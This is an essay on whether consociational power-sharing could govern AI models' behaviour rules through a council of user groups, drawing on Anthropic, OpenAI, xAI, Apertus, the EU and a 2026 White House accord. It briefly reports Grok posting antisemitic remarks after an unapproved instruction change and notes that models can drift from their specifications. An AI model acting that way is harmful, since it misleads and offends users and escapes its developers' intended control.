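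Governments and companies have begun to make some safety commitments despite this rivalry. But the rivalry would affect a segment council even if the developer had no users in China, because American, European, Indian and Gulf users would disagree about which country to fear.

### Could the developer be the threat?

AI users have a powerful outsider in common. The developer belongs to none of their segments, decides how the model behaves and can change it overnight. Religious and secular users might disagree about abortion but both resent a company that raises prices, sells their data or alters answers without consulting them. Opposition to the developer could then hold the council together, as fear of a powerful neighbour held small European states together.

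A shared grievance united many of the separate discussion communities that make up Reddit. In June 2023 thousands of them, on subjects from music to medicine, closed temporarily in protest at new charges for outside apps that used the site's data. They had little in common except that Reddit hosted them. The protest spread widely within days, but Reddit kept the charges and put pressure on the volunteer moderators, and most communities soon reopened. They had acted together but did not form a lasting organisation that could bargain with the company.

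To show that fear of the developer unites its users, researchers would need a survey that finds similar levels of fear in every large segment, and fear of the same conduct. Widespread dislike of AI companies would not be enough, because groups can distrust the developer for opposing reasons. Conservatives who think a model is too progressive and progressives who think it is too conservative both distrust the developer, but they want it to change the model in opposite directions.

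An experiment could then test whether the fear makes people more willing to compromise. Researchers could randomly assign users to read about either a rule the developer had changed without consulting anyone or something neutral, then ask them all to judge the same compromise between religious and secular users. If, in every segment, those who read about the developer were more willing to accept the compromise, that would support the idea. It would be even stronger evidence if religious and secular users gave something up together, such as by cancelling their subscriptions and staying away until the company changed its decision.

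The groups could compete for the developer's favour instead of uniting against it. The developer could give one group a concession to weaken a joint protest, or side with whichever group brought in the most money. The developer would then resemble Syria in Lebanon more than a common enemy, because each group's leaders would gain more by courting the powerful outsider than by bargaining with one another.

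### Two ratings

The condition of overarching loyalties is **unfavourable**. Many people identify with humanity, but that gives them little reason to preserve a particular council. Attachment to a country, profession or product either divides users or leaves many of them out. The rating would improve if users came to see the council as something valuable they had built together.

The evidence for a unifying external threat is **mixed**. Concern about AI crosses party lines in the United States and exists in many countries, and losing control of AI would endanger every group. But users disagree about what the danger is and where it comes from, and nobody has shown that fear of AI or its developers makes them more willing to compromise over a model's behaviour.

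## Can power be shared when the developer keeps the final say?

Developers ask outsiders for advice about their behaviour documents but decide the final text themselves. Power can still be shared under a higher authority, and Northern Ireland and South Tyrol have both done so under national parliaments that could overrule them. But Britain and Italy had made promises to other countries about those regions, whereas a developer that set up a segment council could probably abolish it as soon as a veto became expensive.

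Brendan O'Leary broadly defines power-sharing as any arrangements that stop one agent from holding all the critical power, even temporarily. Levy and O'Flynn (2024), in *Vetoes, deadlock and deliberative umpiring*, start from the same idea and list the kinds of power that count: executive, legislative, judicial, bureaucratic, military and cultural. A developer has no military power, but it holds most of the other kinds within its own product. Its staff write the behaviour document, train the model to follow it and judge whether the model has done so. Competition limits how the developer can use this power, but it doesn't give users a share in it.

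### The state that Lijphart took for granted

Lijphart's nine conditions describe the groups, their leaders and their surroundings, but none mentions a state. His main books on power-sharing have no index entry for "state". He could take the state for granted because Dutch Catholics, Protestants and socialists already had one. A grand coalition needs offices for leaders to fill, proportionality needs posts and money to divide, and a veto needs a fixed lawmaking procedure.

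The omission later became obvious in Bosnia and Iraq, where leaders had to share a state while still rebuilding it. O'Leary now holds that power-sharing requires a functioning state. The sociologist Andreas Wimmer gives two reasons why power-sharing is fragile without a strong state. A poor state can't satisfy every group's demands, and compromise is harder where state institutions developed before independent associations did. A large developer may have enough money, but it has the second problem because its institutions were in place before its users had any associations.

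Some scholars think power-sharing can work without a state. They describe the European Union as a consociation whose segments are its member states, and they point to Somaliland, where clans shared power after it declared independence from Somalia in 1991. In both cases the groups came first and gave some of their power to a common body, much as Althusius thought all political communities formed. With an AI product, the company builds and owns the model, then invites people to use it. Users have given up no power that they could take back, so they can only refuse to use the product.

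Northern Ireland and South Tyrol resemble a segment council more closely, because their groups also share power within limits that someone else sets. But the Northern Irish agreement of 1998 came with a treaty between Britain and Ireland. Italy promised Austria in 1946 that it would protect South Tyrol's German-speakers, and Austria took the matter to the United Nations in 1960 when it thought Italy was not keeping its word. AI users have no outside patron with a comparable claim on the developer.

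A superior authority also changes how leaders bargain. In the classic cases, leaders who could not agree had nobody inside the country to decide for them, and the risk of deadlock gave them a reason to compromise. If a segment council could not agree, the developer could always decide for it, and delegates who expected the developer to take their side would have little reason to compromise.

### Who writes the rules today

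Amanda Askell, a philosopher at Anthropic, led the writing of the constitution that the company published for its model Claude in January 2026. Anthropic also asked some of its own models for comments, but did not say which passages came from them or from its outside experts. As Tech Policy Press points out, no formal democratic oversight shaped the document. The constitution gives Anthropic's official decision-making the final say when the people Claude answers to disagree about safety. Anthropic's stated reason is that current laws and norms make it responsible for training and overseeing Claude, not that it has any special wisdom.

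At OpenAI, any employee can comment on the Model Spec or propose a change. According to OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), dozens of people have written parts of the text, and staff from many departments must approve the final version. The company reports that these staff can often reach consensus once they write down the trade-offs precisely. That is a hopeful sign for a council, although colleagues at one company have much more in common than the delegates would.

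OpenAI also divides its rules into hard rules and defaults. Users cannot change a hard rule, such as the ban on helping someone make a bomb, but they can change a default. For example, a user who wants the model to insult him for fun can usually ask it to. Changeable defaults give individuals some of the freedom that segmental autonomy gives groups, but OpenAI decides which rules users can change.

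A third developer, xAI, began publishing the standing instructions for its model Grok in May 2025, after someone at the company changed them without approval and Grok started bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa in answers about other subjects. In July xAI added an instruction not to shy away from politically incorrect claims if they were well supported. Grok soon posted antisemitic remarks, and xAI removed the instruction within days. Outsiders could read the new instruction and complain about its effects, but they could not block it beforehand.

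### What OpenAI did with the views of 1,000 people

OpenAI has gone further than most developers in asking the public about particular answers. *Sharing the latest Model Spec* (2025) describes pilot studies with about 1,000 people that led to some changes in the Spec. *Collective alignment* (2025) describes a larger exercise that followed in August, for which OpenAI recruited about 1,000 people in 19 countries, all of whom could read English. Roughly a third lived in the United States. Each participant saw 5 to 20 requests on which people's values might differ, ranked four possible answers to each and explained the ranking.

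OpenAI had one of its models, GPT-5 Thinking, rank the same answers according to the Model Spec, which the participants did not read, and compared its rankings with theirs. The rankings agreed about 80 per cent of the time. If OpenAI counted pairs of answers placed in the same order, a random ranking would have agreed about half the time. Disagreement was concentrated on political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

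An average agreement of 80 per cent could include a minority that disagreed with the document more often than not. If four-fifths of the participants agreed with it 90 per cent of the time and the other fifth only 40 per cent, the average would still be 80 per cent. Someone designing a segment council would need to know whether the disagreement was spread evenly or came mostly from, say, religious participants. OpenAI acknowledges that differences among participants matter and left them for later research.

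OpenAI turned the disagreements into proposals in two ways. In one, a model looked for patterns, drafted changes and kept those that brought the document closer to people's rankings. In the other, a researcher read the responses and wrote the proposals. OpenAI's internal reviewers then decided what to adopt, and they also considered risks that participants were not asked about, such as mass manipulation. Nobody checked the final wording with the participants.

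OwnYourAI's *Enterprise AI Analysis* (2025) and LLMBase's *OpenAI Collective Alignment Model Spec Update* (2025) report the same outcome. OpenAI clarified that its models may write political material for a broad audience about any politician or party. It rejected proposals to let models tailor such material more closely to particular people and postponed a proposal to allow erotica for consenting adults, although many participants supported both. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* attribute several improvements in the September 2025 version of the Model Spec to the exercise.

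OpenAI then changed its position on the erotica proposal without another public decision. In October 2025 its chief executive, Sam Altman, announced that ChatGPT would offer erotica to adults, and in March 2026 the company dropped the plan. Axios' *What OpenAI's erotica retreat really means* (2026) reports that OpenAI had trouble in tests keeping out references to incest and bestiality. One analyst also pointed to public pressure over child safety, and another thought the company did not want to frighten investors. OpenAI had the same survey result throughout, but its judgement of the technical and commercial risks changed.

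Dropping the plan may well have been right, since OpenAI notes that participants judged erotica without weighing it against children's safety. But if a council had approved the plan after months of bargaining, perhaps in exchange for something religious users wanted, the company's reversal would have undone half of the deal and left the other half in place.

In *CoVal*, Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues (2026) drew further on the same participants' responses, publishing 986 requests with about 15,000 criteria for a good answer, many in the participants' own words. They also made a shorter version that keeps up to four highly rated, compatible criteria for each request. In a follow-up study, 982 people preferred the answer that scored better on these criteria a little over 60 per cent of the time.

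The short list can lose a minority's wishes even when nobody means to exclude them. One request was about the economic advantages of polygyny (the marriage of one man to several women) in rural Senegal. The full list includes a criterion that the answer should explain the Islamic context, but the short list does not. Hitzig and colleagues warn that the short list often reflects the dominant views among the participants. They offer both lists as tools for studying disagreement, and neither lets a group keep a criterion that the majority rates lower.

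### How much power have developers given away?

*Democratic AI is Possible* provides a scale of how far a developer has transferred its power to a democratic process. The last column of this table shows where the cases above fall on that scale.

| Level | What the public process does | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| L0 | Nothing: the developer decides alone | Anthropic's 2026 constitution, Grok's instructions |
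| L1 | Advises the developer when asked | OpenAI's 2025 survey, Collective Constitutional AI |
| L2 | Writes complete rules, which take effect unless the developer amends or vetoes them by a procedure set beforehand | None of these |
| L3 | Makes binding decisions | None of these |
| L4 | Starts automatically when a set condition is met, and its decisions bind | None of these |
| L5 | Also controls when and how such processes take place | None of these |

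Anthropic consulted experts on its constitution, but the constitution stays at L0 because the scale counts only processes whose participants are equal in some important sense. Collective Constitutional AI reaches L1, and Anthropic later used one of the resulting principles to train a released model. OpenAI's survey is also at L1 because the company chose the questions, interpreted the answers and decided what to do with them.

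A segment council would have to reach at least L3, since the developer keeps a veto at L2. Even L3 might not be enough, because if the developer could decide which questions went to the council, it could avoid the council's veto on abortion by never putting abortion on the agenda. L4 would solve this by requiring the council's consent whenever the developer changed certain rules. The council would need L5 to protect its own membership and procedures.

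But a high level does not guarantee that the groups share power among themselves, because the scale measures how much power the developer gives up, while Lijphart's institutions concern who receives it. A randomly chosen assembly at L5 could outvote its Muslim members on every religious question. A council at L1 could give every group an equal voice and still achieve nothing.

### Three powers above the groups

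Bosnia is the best-known case of groups sharing power under an official who can overrule them. The High Representative, whom outside governments appoint, has the final authority to interpret the civilian part of the 1995 peace settlement. Since 1997 High Representatives have also imposed laws and dismissed officials. Some of these decisions were plainly useful. In 1998 the High Representative introduced licence plates with only letters common to the Latin and Cyrillic alphabets, so that drivers could cross the country without revealing where they came from.

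The drawback is that local leaders can refuse an unpopular compromise and let the High Representative impose it. Similarly, Christian delegates on a segment council might privately accept a rule on same-sex relationships but vote against it to satisfy their users, leaving the developer to take the blame. Levy and O'Flynn note that the High Representative's own accountability is in serious doubt.

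Comparing a developer to the High Representative is too generous to the developer. The High Representative is not meant to profit from Bosnians' choices, and outside governments created the post to help the country govern itself. A developer sells its product to the groups whose dispute it would settle, and it has no plan to leave. Bosnians also elect their own parliament, which can pass laws that the High Representative never changes or blocks.

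A harsher comparison is with what Ian Lustick called control, in which one segment runs the state in its own interest. In 1979 he likened power-sharing to a balanced scale and control to a puppeteer with his puppet.

A developer is not a segment of its users, and it wants money from all of them, so it has a reason to keep each group reasonably content. Users can also leave a developer far more easily than Catholics could leave Northern Ireland. But the developer's staff have their own values. If the secular lean that Zhang and colleagues found in leading models reflects the preferences of the people who train them, religious users may experience something like control by another group, even though nobody intended to dominate them. The lean could also come from the training text, so the finding does not show who is responsible.

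Facebook's user votes are the closest precedent among technology companies. After an outcry over its terms of service in 2009, the company promised to hold a vote whenever a proposed change to its governing documents drew more than 7,000 comments. The result would bind Facebook if more than 30 per cent of active users took part; otherwise it would be advisory. None of the three votes held came near that threshold.

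The last vote, in December 2012, was on a package of changes that included ending the voting system. About 669,000 people voted, and 88 per cent opposed the changes. But Facebook had about a billion users, so a binding result needed some 300 million votes, and the company went ahead with the changes.

A segment council would avoid the turnout problem, because twenty delegates can all attend. But the developer could still abolish the council, as Facebook abolished its user vote under rules the company had written, which counted users' silence in its favour. In a state with power-sharing, the groups normally have a say over changes to the constitution as well as over ordinary laws. A council would need a similar say over its own rules, so that the developer could not remove a group's veto without that group's consent.

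### When a veto protects the developer's choice

Deadlock can favour the developer, because when a council vetoes a rule on a new subject, the model still answers based on its training, which the developer controls.

Suppose we score a model's answers about sexual morality from 0 for fully traditional to 100 for fully secular. The Muslim delegates want 20, the secular delegates want 90, and each side prefers answers closer to its own position. Whether training leaves the model at 40 or at 80, the delegates can't move it, because the secular delegates will veto any proposal to lower the score and the Muslim delegates will veto any proposal to raise it.

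The same thing happens at every starting point between 20 and 90, because any move takes the model further from what one side wants. The two vetoes therefore protect whatever the developer chose within that range. They constrain the developer only if it starts outside the range. If the model began at 100, for example, both sides would agree to move it to 90. In this simple case, a council with strong vetoes leaves the developer with nearly as much power as before, and lets it blame the delegates for the deadlock.

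Trading across several subjects would help, since each side could give way where it cared less. An agreed fallback could help too. Suppose the model had to decline to discuss a subject until the council settled it, and each side thought this as bad as an answer 75 points from its ideal. The Muslim delegates would then prefer any answer below 95 over silence, and the secular delegates any answer above 15, so every compromise between their ideals of 20 and 90 would be better for both than no agreement. But users who needed an answer would suffer in the meantime, and a group that wanted silence could get it by vetoing every proposal.

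Belgium uses a less drastic fallback. When parliament has not passed a budget, the government can spend roughly a twelfth of the previous year's amount each month, which kept public services running during the 541 days without a full government in 2010 and 2011. A council could similarly require a new model to treat a disputed subject as the previous model did.

A council would have to compare the old and new models' answers, because keeping the same written rule does not guarantee the same behaviour. OpenAI acknowledges that training can accidentally teach a model to depart from the Model Spec, and that a model may apply what it learned in unintended ways. The company has published test scenarios to detect such departures, and the council could use similar ones to check that a new model still answers disputed questions as the old one did. When an ability is new, a veto has no earlier behaviour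 to preserve. This was the case when OpenAI had to add rules for agents, models that act on a user's behalf.

### Who would judge whether a veto was fair?

Delegates could also use their vetoes too freely. Members of Northern Ireland's Assembly can block a measure with a "petition of concern", which means the measure can pass only with support from both communities. Levy and O'Flynn count 159 such petitions, on subjects including the Irish language, abortion and planning reform, and not all of them seem to involve a community's vital interests.

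In 2020 the parties agreed to use petitions only as a last resort, to give written reasons and to allow 14 days for consideration. Nobody submitted one for the next two years. But in February 2022 the Democratic Unionists brought down the government over post-Brexit trade rules, and this paralysed the Assembly too. The limits on the formal veto did not prevent them from walking out. Religious delegates on a segment council could also walk out, even if an umpire had the power to overturn their vetoes.

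Levy and O'Flynn nevertheless think an umpire could reduce deadlock by upholding some vetoes, overturning others and publishing reasons that help the groups predict later decisions. They suggest three ways to judge a dispute. The umpire could ask whether a group has offered reasons that others could accept. It could also look for interests that are compatible even when the groups' demands are not. In 1978, for example, Egypt and Israel both wanted control of the Sinai Peninsula, but Egypt cared mainly about owning it and Israel about its own security, so Egypt recovered the land and agreed to keep troops out of much of it. Where the groups' interests do conflict, the umpire would ask whether each side had given the other's losses fair weight.

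These standards are rather vague, so Levy and O'Flynn borrow the proportionality tests that courts use when rights conflict. Courts commonly ask whether a milder measure would achieve the same aim. An umpire for the council might then overturn a veto on the whole section about sexuality if an exception for religious education would protect the group's interest. The umpire would have to know the groups well, since what counts as vital differs between them and changes over time.

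Levy and O'Flynn prefer a commission or a small citizens' panel to a court as the umpire, partly because political controversy could damage a court's other work. For AI, the developer would be a particularly poor umpire, because it could uphold the vetoes that suited it and overturn the rest. An independent umpire would also have to judge the developer's conduct. In its 2025 exercise, OpenAI sorted proposals into clarifications and changes of principle. If only changes of principle needed the council's consent, the developer could avoid a veto by calling a change a clarification, unless someone else could reclassify it.

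Meta, which owns Facebook, funds an Oversight Board through a trust. The board's decisions about individual posts bind the company, but its advice on general policy does not. According to Tech Policy Press, the board also cannot handle the large number of appeals and has no direct connection to users. A similar board for AI could correct one offensive answer while leaving in place the rule that produced it.

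### Why leave the decision to the developer?

A developer can respond to danger much faster than a council. In June 2025 OpenAI withdrew a new version of its model o4-mini less than a week after releasing it, because monitoring tools had detected an increase in flagged content. A developer's staff also know about risks that delegates might not see, and some of these are hard to explain publicly without helping people exploit them.

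The developer may also be legally liable for what its model does. If a model gives dangerous medical advice, the injured person will probably sue the developer rather than the Hindu delegates. The developer could reasonably refuse a rule its lawyers thought illegal.

These are good reasons for reserving some decisions to the developer, but they don't justify a final say over everything. Whether a model should describe same-sex relationships as morally acceptable is seldom an emergency, and in many countries the law leaves the answer open. A council's charter could let the developer act alone against serious danger or illegality, and require it to explain its decision afterwards. The developer might interpret these exceptions too broadly, so an umpire would have to enforce their limits. *Democratic AI is Possible* leaves room for something similar at L3, where decisions are binding unless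 a procedure agreed beforehand finds them infeasible.

The most fundamental argument for letting the developer keep the final say is that users who dislike its rules can leave. Steingrüber and Baum (2025), in *Justifications for Democratizing AI Alignment and Their Prospects*, consider an assistant that refuses to buy meat for its owner. Its rules impose someone else's values on him, but he is not coerced if he can easily use another assistant or go to the shop himself. The assistant is then like a supermarket that stocks only vegan food. The assistant would be coercive if it were the standard way to shop and very hard to avoid.

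If several models with different values are available for every purpose, developers can make the rules without coercing anyone, and users need a vote less. Masley reaches a similar conclusion from a different argument. He would rather see communities with radically different beliefs have their own powerful models than see one model presented as representing everybody.

The argument depends on how easily people can switch. Employees and students may have to use the model their company or school chose. Someone who has relied on one assistant for years could lose its memory of their work and habits by switching. Switching also achieves little if the alternatives share the same values, as the 21 models that Zhang and colleagues tested largely did. Steingrüber and Baum want safeguards against both monopolies and models that are too uniformly aligned.

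Competition alone is unlikely to produce a council where it would do the most good. Users most need a council's protection when switching is hard, but the developer can then refuse to share power without losing many customers. Easier switching gives the developer more reason to please users, but they also need the council less.

Steingrüber and Baum also doubt that public participation would fully solve the problem of coercion. People who disagree deeply may agree only on a few bland principles, and someone must then add enough detail to make a model usable. With a segment council, the developer would probably do this. The procedure also needs justification, since a secular user might reject a religious veto as unfair before any bargaining began. A council would therefore not automatically be more legitimate than the developer, although these objections don't make the developer's authority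 legitimate.

### What could hold a developer to its promise?

*Democratic AI is Possible* distinguishes a developer's ability to commit publicly to a process from its ability to bind itself legally or technically to the result. A developer could make a public commitment right away, but only a binding one would help a council that had become inconvenient to the developer.

A company charter could require the council's consent for any change to the behaviour document, and each group's consent for any change to that requirement. The owners would first have to agree. In an interview that Masley quotes, Mustafa Suleyman describes a plan to turn DeepMind into a "global interest company" with a legal duty to consider everyone its decisions affected. Google's parent company, Alphabet, backed out of the plan after Google's outside ethics board collapsed, and DeepMind became fully part of Google.

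Outside trustees could guard such a charter. Anthropic has a Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose members have no financial stake in the company and can choose some of its directors. They are supposed to represent the public benefit rather than particular user groups. Anthropic said in 2023 that a large enough supermajority of shareholders could change the trust's powers without the trustees' consent. This is a sensible precaution against trustees behaving badly, but a group relying on the trustees to protect its veto would also be relying on the shareholders.

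A contract would give the groups a promise they could enforce themselves. Suppose a network of Catholic schools, a Muslim charity and a humanist association together paid a developer 60 million dollars a year, on condition that it not change certain rules without their consent. If it broke the promise, they could withhold payment or sue. But if keeping an old rule would cost the developer 100 million dollars in business, it might prefer to break the contract, unless the penalty was larger. Groups that could not afford a contract would have no protection.

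Governments can use their own contracts in the same way, as in the Tech Policy Press proposal for a citizens' panel. Its members would take a three-month course on AI and then choose which constitutions are acceptable. Their choices would normally stand for two years. A developer could still decline federal contracts, so the panel's power over it would depend on how much it wanted the government's business.

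A law could go further and make it illegal to release a model without the council's consent. That would bind the developer most firmly, but it would place the legislature above the groups, and its majority could rewrite the council's rules. Regulators can also demand promises when a company needs something from them. In 2025, the attorneys general of Delaware and California obtained commitments on safety and governance before allowing OpenAI to restructure.

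A developer might accept a temporary limit on its power more readily than a permanent one. *Democratic AI is Possible* suggests, for example, that a process could have binding authority for two years. A council could begin with a few rules on religion, an outside umpire and a penalty that the developer could not cancel during the trial. The first veto that was expensive for the developer would show whether it kept its promise.

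### Rating the precondition

AI users don't share a state, though Lijphart's nine conditions don't include one. A council needs the groups to jointly hold powers that nobody can easily take back. This precondition is **unfavourable** because the developers examined here have only asked for advice. Contracts, trustees or legislation could improve the rating, but a developer's promise to respect a veto would not be enough if the developer could withdraw it alone.

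## Would the conditions hold better within one country, among states or among developers?

Lijphart's conditions would hold best within a single country that already shares power, such as Switzerland, and worst among the world's states. The six AI companies that signed a safety accord at the White House in September 2026 fall in between. They could bargain fairly easily, but none of them represents users. A Swiss agreement, however, would cover only one publicly funded model and leave out nearly everyone who uses AI.

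### Who wrote the rules for Switzerland's model?

Two Swiss federal universities, ETH Zurich and EPFL in Lausanne, built the language model Apertus with the national supercomputing centre in Lugano and first released it in September 2025. EPFL's announcement of the latest version, *Apertus 1.5*, describes the long-term goal as a "sovereign" AI infrastructure that offers an alternative to commercial models.

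Apertus has a behaviour document for controversial subjects, the Swiss AI Charter. According to the model's technical report, *Apertus* (2025), the project based the charter on Swiss and global constitutional norms. The Decoder reports that the charter's values include neutrality and consensus-building, and that a separate language model checks Apertus's answers against it.

The project consulted the public about principles it had already set out. It surveyed 163 Swiss residents, recruited through Prolific (an online service for finding research participants) and a laboratory at ETH Zurich, mainly to see whether respondents broadly agreed with the charter. The results gave the researchers confidence that the charter captures shared Swiss values. They plan to let other institutions and communities help refine it later.

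The residents took part as individuals, and there is no sign that any language community or church had a seat or a veto. The project's three institutions are in the German-, French- and Italian-speaking parts of the country, but their researchers have no mandate from speakers of those languages. The training data include Romansh, the smallest national language, which helps the model write Romansh but gives Romansh-speakers no say over the model's rules.

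The survey was also too small to show what each group thought. About 8 per cent of Switzerland's residents have Italian as a main language, so a sample that matched the population would contain about 13 Italian-speakers and perhaps one Romansh-speaker. If all 13 Italian-speakers rejected a principle that everyone else accepted, overall agreement would still be 92 per cent.

Apertus's makers applied Swiss traditions to the model's answers more than to the way they wrote its rules. Andrea-Emilio Rizzoli, who directs an AI institute in Lugano, says in USI's *Apertus* that they wanted the answers to align with the principles of Swiss democracy. The model's standing instructions, which appear in LM Studio's *apertus 2509*, are to emphasise consensus-building and federalism. A few researchers could choose such rules without bargaining with anyone, and the model's answers could still favour consensus.

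### How Switzerland could share power over a model

Switzerland already has a procedure that could give groups more influence. Before the government sends an important bill to parliament, it normally gives the cantons (the federal states), parties and interest groups at least three months to comment. Once parliament has passed a law, 50,000 citizens can force a referendum on it. An organisation with many supporters can therefore threaten a referendum if the government ignores its comments. If parliament put the charter into law, churches, humanist associations and language organisations could make the same threat.

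Bosnia's constitution reserves seats for named groups, but the law would not need to. Political scientists call this fixed representation "corporate" power-sharing, and a more flexible kind "liberal". The Swiss constitution is flexible, saying only that the cabinet should appropriately represent the country's regions and languages. A committee for the charter could follow the same principle, so that a Buddhist or someone who rejected every label could still serve on it. Farag and colleagues found that power-sharing generally has positive effects whatever its institutional form, so the flexible version need not be weaker.

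Supporters of consociational theory have not always studied whole countries, so there is some precedent for applying it to one public model. Lijphart credits Jürg Steiner with showing the advantages of studying power-sharing in particular sectors and institutions. A national broadcaster would be a natural comparison for a public model, since groups can share control of a broadcaster without sharing control of everything else.

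Apertus is open, so anyone can download and adapt it. This would help such an arrangement by letting a Catholic school network, for example, make its own version without asking the other groups. But it would also weaken the arrangement, because a company could remove a rule that the groups had spent months negotiating. The groups' veto would protect only the official version and would have no effect on the commercial models that many Swiss people use at work.

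### What the United Nations has set up

Apertus has one country's institutions behind it. The United Nations has much wider membership but much less power over any model. In August 2025 the General Assembly created two bodies for non-military AI. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has 40 experts who serve in a personal capacity, no more than two of any nationality. Its annual report summarises evidence but does not prescribe policy. The Global Dialogue on AI Governance is a forum where governments and other interested parties discuss cooperation. The Assembly scheduled the first meeting for Geneva in July 2026 and the second for New York in 2027.

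Neither body has the authority to write or block a rule in a behaviour document. They could still help delegates prepare for a bargain, because delegates who accept the same evidence have less to argue about. But the United States, the country with the most influence over leading developers, has resisted even this limited role. When the Assembly approved the panel's members in February 2026, 117 states voted in favour, and only the United States and Paraguay voted against.

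If the UN's 193 members agreed to negotiate norms for AI models, each with a veto, there would be 18,528 pairs of governments, compared with 45 pairs on a council of ten groups. Governments usually reduce the number of negotiating parties by forming regional blocs, but a bloc leader could not promise that each member would give up its veto.

Governments would also be poor representatives of many users. India's delegate would speak for both Hindus and Muslims, who might want different rules. The delegate of a country that punishes homosexuality might argue for answers that condemn gay users. A council of religious groups would also represent dissenters poorly, but a gay user could at least ask to be counted as secular, which would be easier than choosing his government's delegate.

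### Is the European Union a consociation?

Scholars have argued since the 1990s about whether power-sharing theory applies above the level of the state, and the European Union has been their main example. Lijphart lists it among the cases to which others have applied his theory. Its institutions resemble the four he described:

- The leaders of all 27 member states sit together in the European Council, much like a grand coalition.
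- Decisions on taxation, most foreign policy and the admission of new members need unanimity, so each state has a veto on them.
- Germany has 96 seats in the European Parliament and Malta has 6. Germany has about 150 times as many people, so small states get far more than a proportional share.
- Member states largely run their own schools and health services, which is a form of segmental autonomy.

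The Union's members have also quarrelled over vital interests. In 1965 France began a seven-month boycott of the Community's main decision-making meetings, partly to prevent a move to majority voting. The boycott ended with the Luxembourg Compromise of 1966, in which governments agreed to seek a solution acceptable to all when a state's very important interests were at stake. France insisted that in such cases discussion must continue until everyone agreed. The other five governments did not accept this, but for years states treated the compromise as giving each of them a veto.

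The British scholar Paul Taylor used consociational theory to explain why such a union might not turn into a single nation. National leaders want the gains from cooperation, but their positions depend on leading separate countries, so they have a reason to keep their peoples distinct while working closely together. The delegates on a segment council might acquire the same interest in keeping groups distinct, since a Christian delegate would lose her seat if users stopped identifying with religious groups.

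The main objection is that EU member states are not segments of one society, which is why Farag and colleagues left studies of the EU as a whole out of their survey. Dutch Catholics and Protestants shared one state, whereas France and Poland each have their own parliament, courts and army. Some member states are also divided internally. Belgium, for example, has one seat in the European Council but two large language communities. A state can also leave, as Britain did in 2020, and take its territory and institutions with it.

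The European Union would score near the top of Lijphart's scale for plural societies. An observer can list the member states exactly, count their people and see that most parties and trade unions follow national borders. European elections come close to a "segmental census", since each country elects a fixed number of members, mostly from national parties. But the high score would not settle the matter, because it would result from the members being separate societies, as the objection says.

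The objection is convincing as a matter of definition, but the Union still offers evidence about how bargaining works above the state. Its leaders can sometimes keep much of an agreement that their followers reject. In 2005 French and Dutch voters turned down a European constitution that every member government had signed. Much of its content returned in the Lisbon Treaty, which both countries ratified without another referendum. In Northern Ireland, by contrast, Faulkner's government fell when his followers deserted him. Bypassing followers makes bargaining easier but weakens its claim to be democratic.

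The Union has also shown that states can agree on binding rules for AI. In late 2023 France, Germany and Italy resisted strict obligations for general-purpose models and preferred codes of conduct. After a compromise, all 27 governments endorsed the AI Act in February 2024. The Act covers matters such as safety, transparency and copyright, but not what a model should say about abortion. Malta and Sweden, whose abortion laws are very different, would find a rule on that much harder to negotiate. The UN would have the same disagreements among many more states, without the Union's courts or its power to make law.

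### Six companies at one table

The companies that train the models don't need a new law to change what their models do. On 29 September 2026 President Trump and leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which uses the administration's new name for AI. As Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, explains, the accord says that companies training and deploying the most advanced models should have four layers of control:

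1. Internal controls monitor a model's capabilities and alignment, including cyber, biological and chemical risks.
2. An internal team checks that those controls work.
3. An outside auditor or evaluator assesses them.
4. An independent committee of the board oversees the process.

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set standards and best practices. The accord creates no legal requirements, although Trump called it morally binding and, according to Basu's *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (2026), compared it to "a constitution". On 3 December, the heads of the administration's AI task force and company leaders agreed on deadlines for four of the accord's goals (Political Wire, *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines*, 2026). The companies are to hire their outside auditors by the end of the month. Stan's *White House says AI labs will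 hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (2026) adds that control standards and board reviews are due in January.

This looks much like the "elite cartel" in Lijphart's early definition of power-sharing. A few rival leaders meet, agree on limits to their rivalry and return to organisations that they can largely direct. These leaders also acted under pressure. Basu describes the accord as a response to the most alarming run of AI safety failures so far. Similarly, Farag and colleagues quote the political scientist Nic Cheeseman, who says that African leaders usually reach power-sharing deals amid insurgency or crisis, and that the deals tend to have modest aims, such as a ceasefire and a division of senior posts.

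Developers don't have Faulkner's problem, because a chief executive can tell staff to put a concession into the next version of the model. The executive can also do this without asking users. A developer that accepts an unpopular rule risks losing customers, just as a Dutch Catholic leader who gave away funding for Catholic schools risked losing Catholic votes. But if all six companies accept the rule, those customers have fewer alternatives.

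A bargain between companies and a government is closer to corporatism, in which the state negotiates policy with organised interests, usually employers and unions. Lijphart notes that Gerhard Lehmbruch, another founder of power-sharing theory, insisted that corporatism and consociational democracy were closely connected. But unions in a corporatist system represent people whom employers do not. No union, consumer organisation or religious body signed the White House accord.

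The accord also avoids the disputes that a segment council would have to settle. Its clearest rule about a model's conduct is that models should not hack or access technical systems in unintended ways, which Christian and secular users can both support. We don't know whether the same six companies could agree on erotica or same-sex relationships. Their products have differed on such questions, and a distinctive character can help a company sell its model.

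All six companies face the same American government, so they all have reason to show they can regulate themselves. But the government can also divide them, because each may seek its favour. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, whom Basu calls a "MAGA bogeyman", described the accord as only a start. Trump's adviser David Sacks presented it as evidence that the companies were accepting responsibility. A company that wants looser rules could wait for the government to take its side instead of making concessions to the others.

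### When does a bargain become an illegal cartel?

Although a cartel of political elites can prevent a civil war, a cartel of companies can deprive customers of better or cheaper products. Section 1 of the US Sherman Act forbids companies from making agreements that unreasonably restrain trade.

A lawsuit over a different alleged agreement shows the risk. On 18 September 2026, before the accord, four consumers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, the AI business of Elon Musk's SpaceX. They allege that the companies agreed to slow the improvement of their models. CBS News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal deal* reports the argument that a slowdown would make paid subscriptions less valuable.

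The complaint relies on executives' public statements. Amodei wrote that companies would need a narrow antitrust waiver for certain safety conversations. Two days later, Sam Altman said that OpenAI did not intend to wait for one. Stan (2026) explains in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* that the complaint treats the request for a waiver as a sign that the companies knew the legal risk. It does not allege that their safety concerns are fake. Even without a ruling, the complaint may make companies cautious about discussing joint rules at all.

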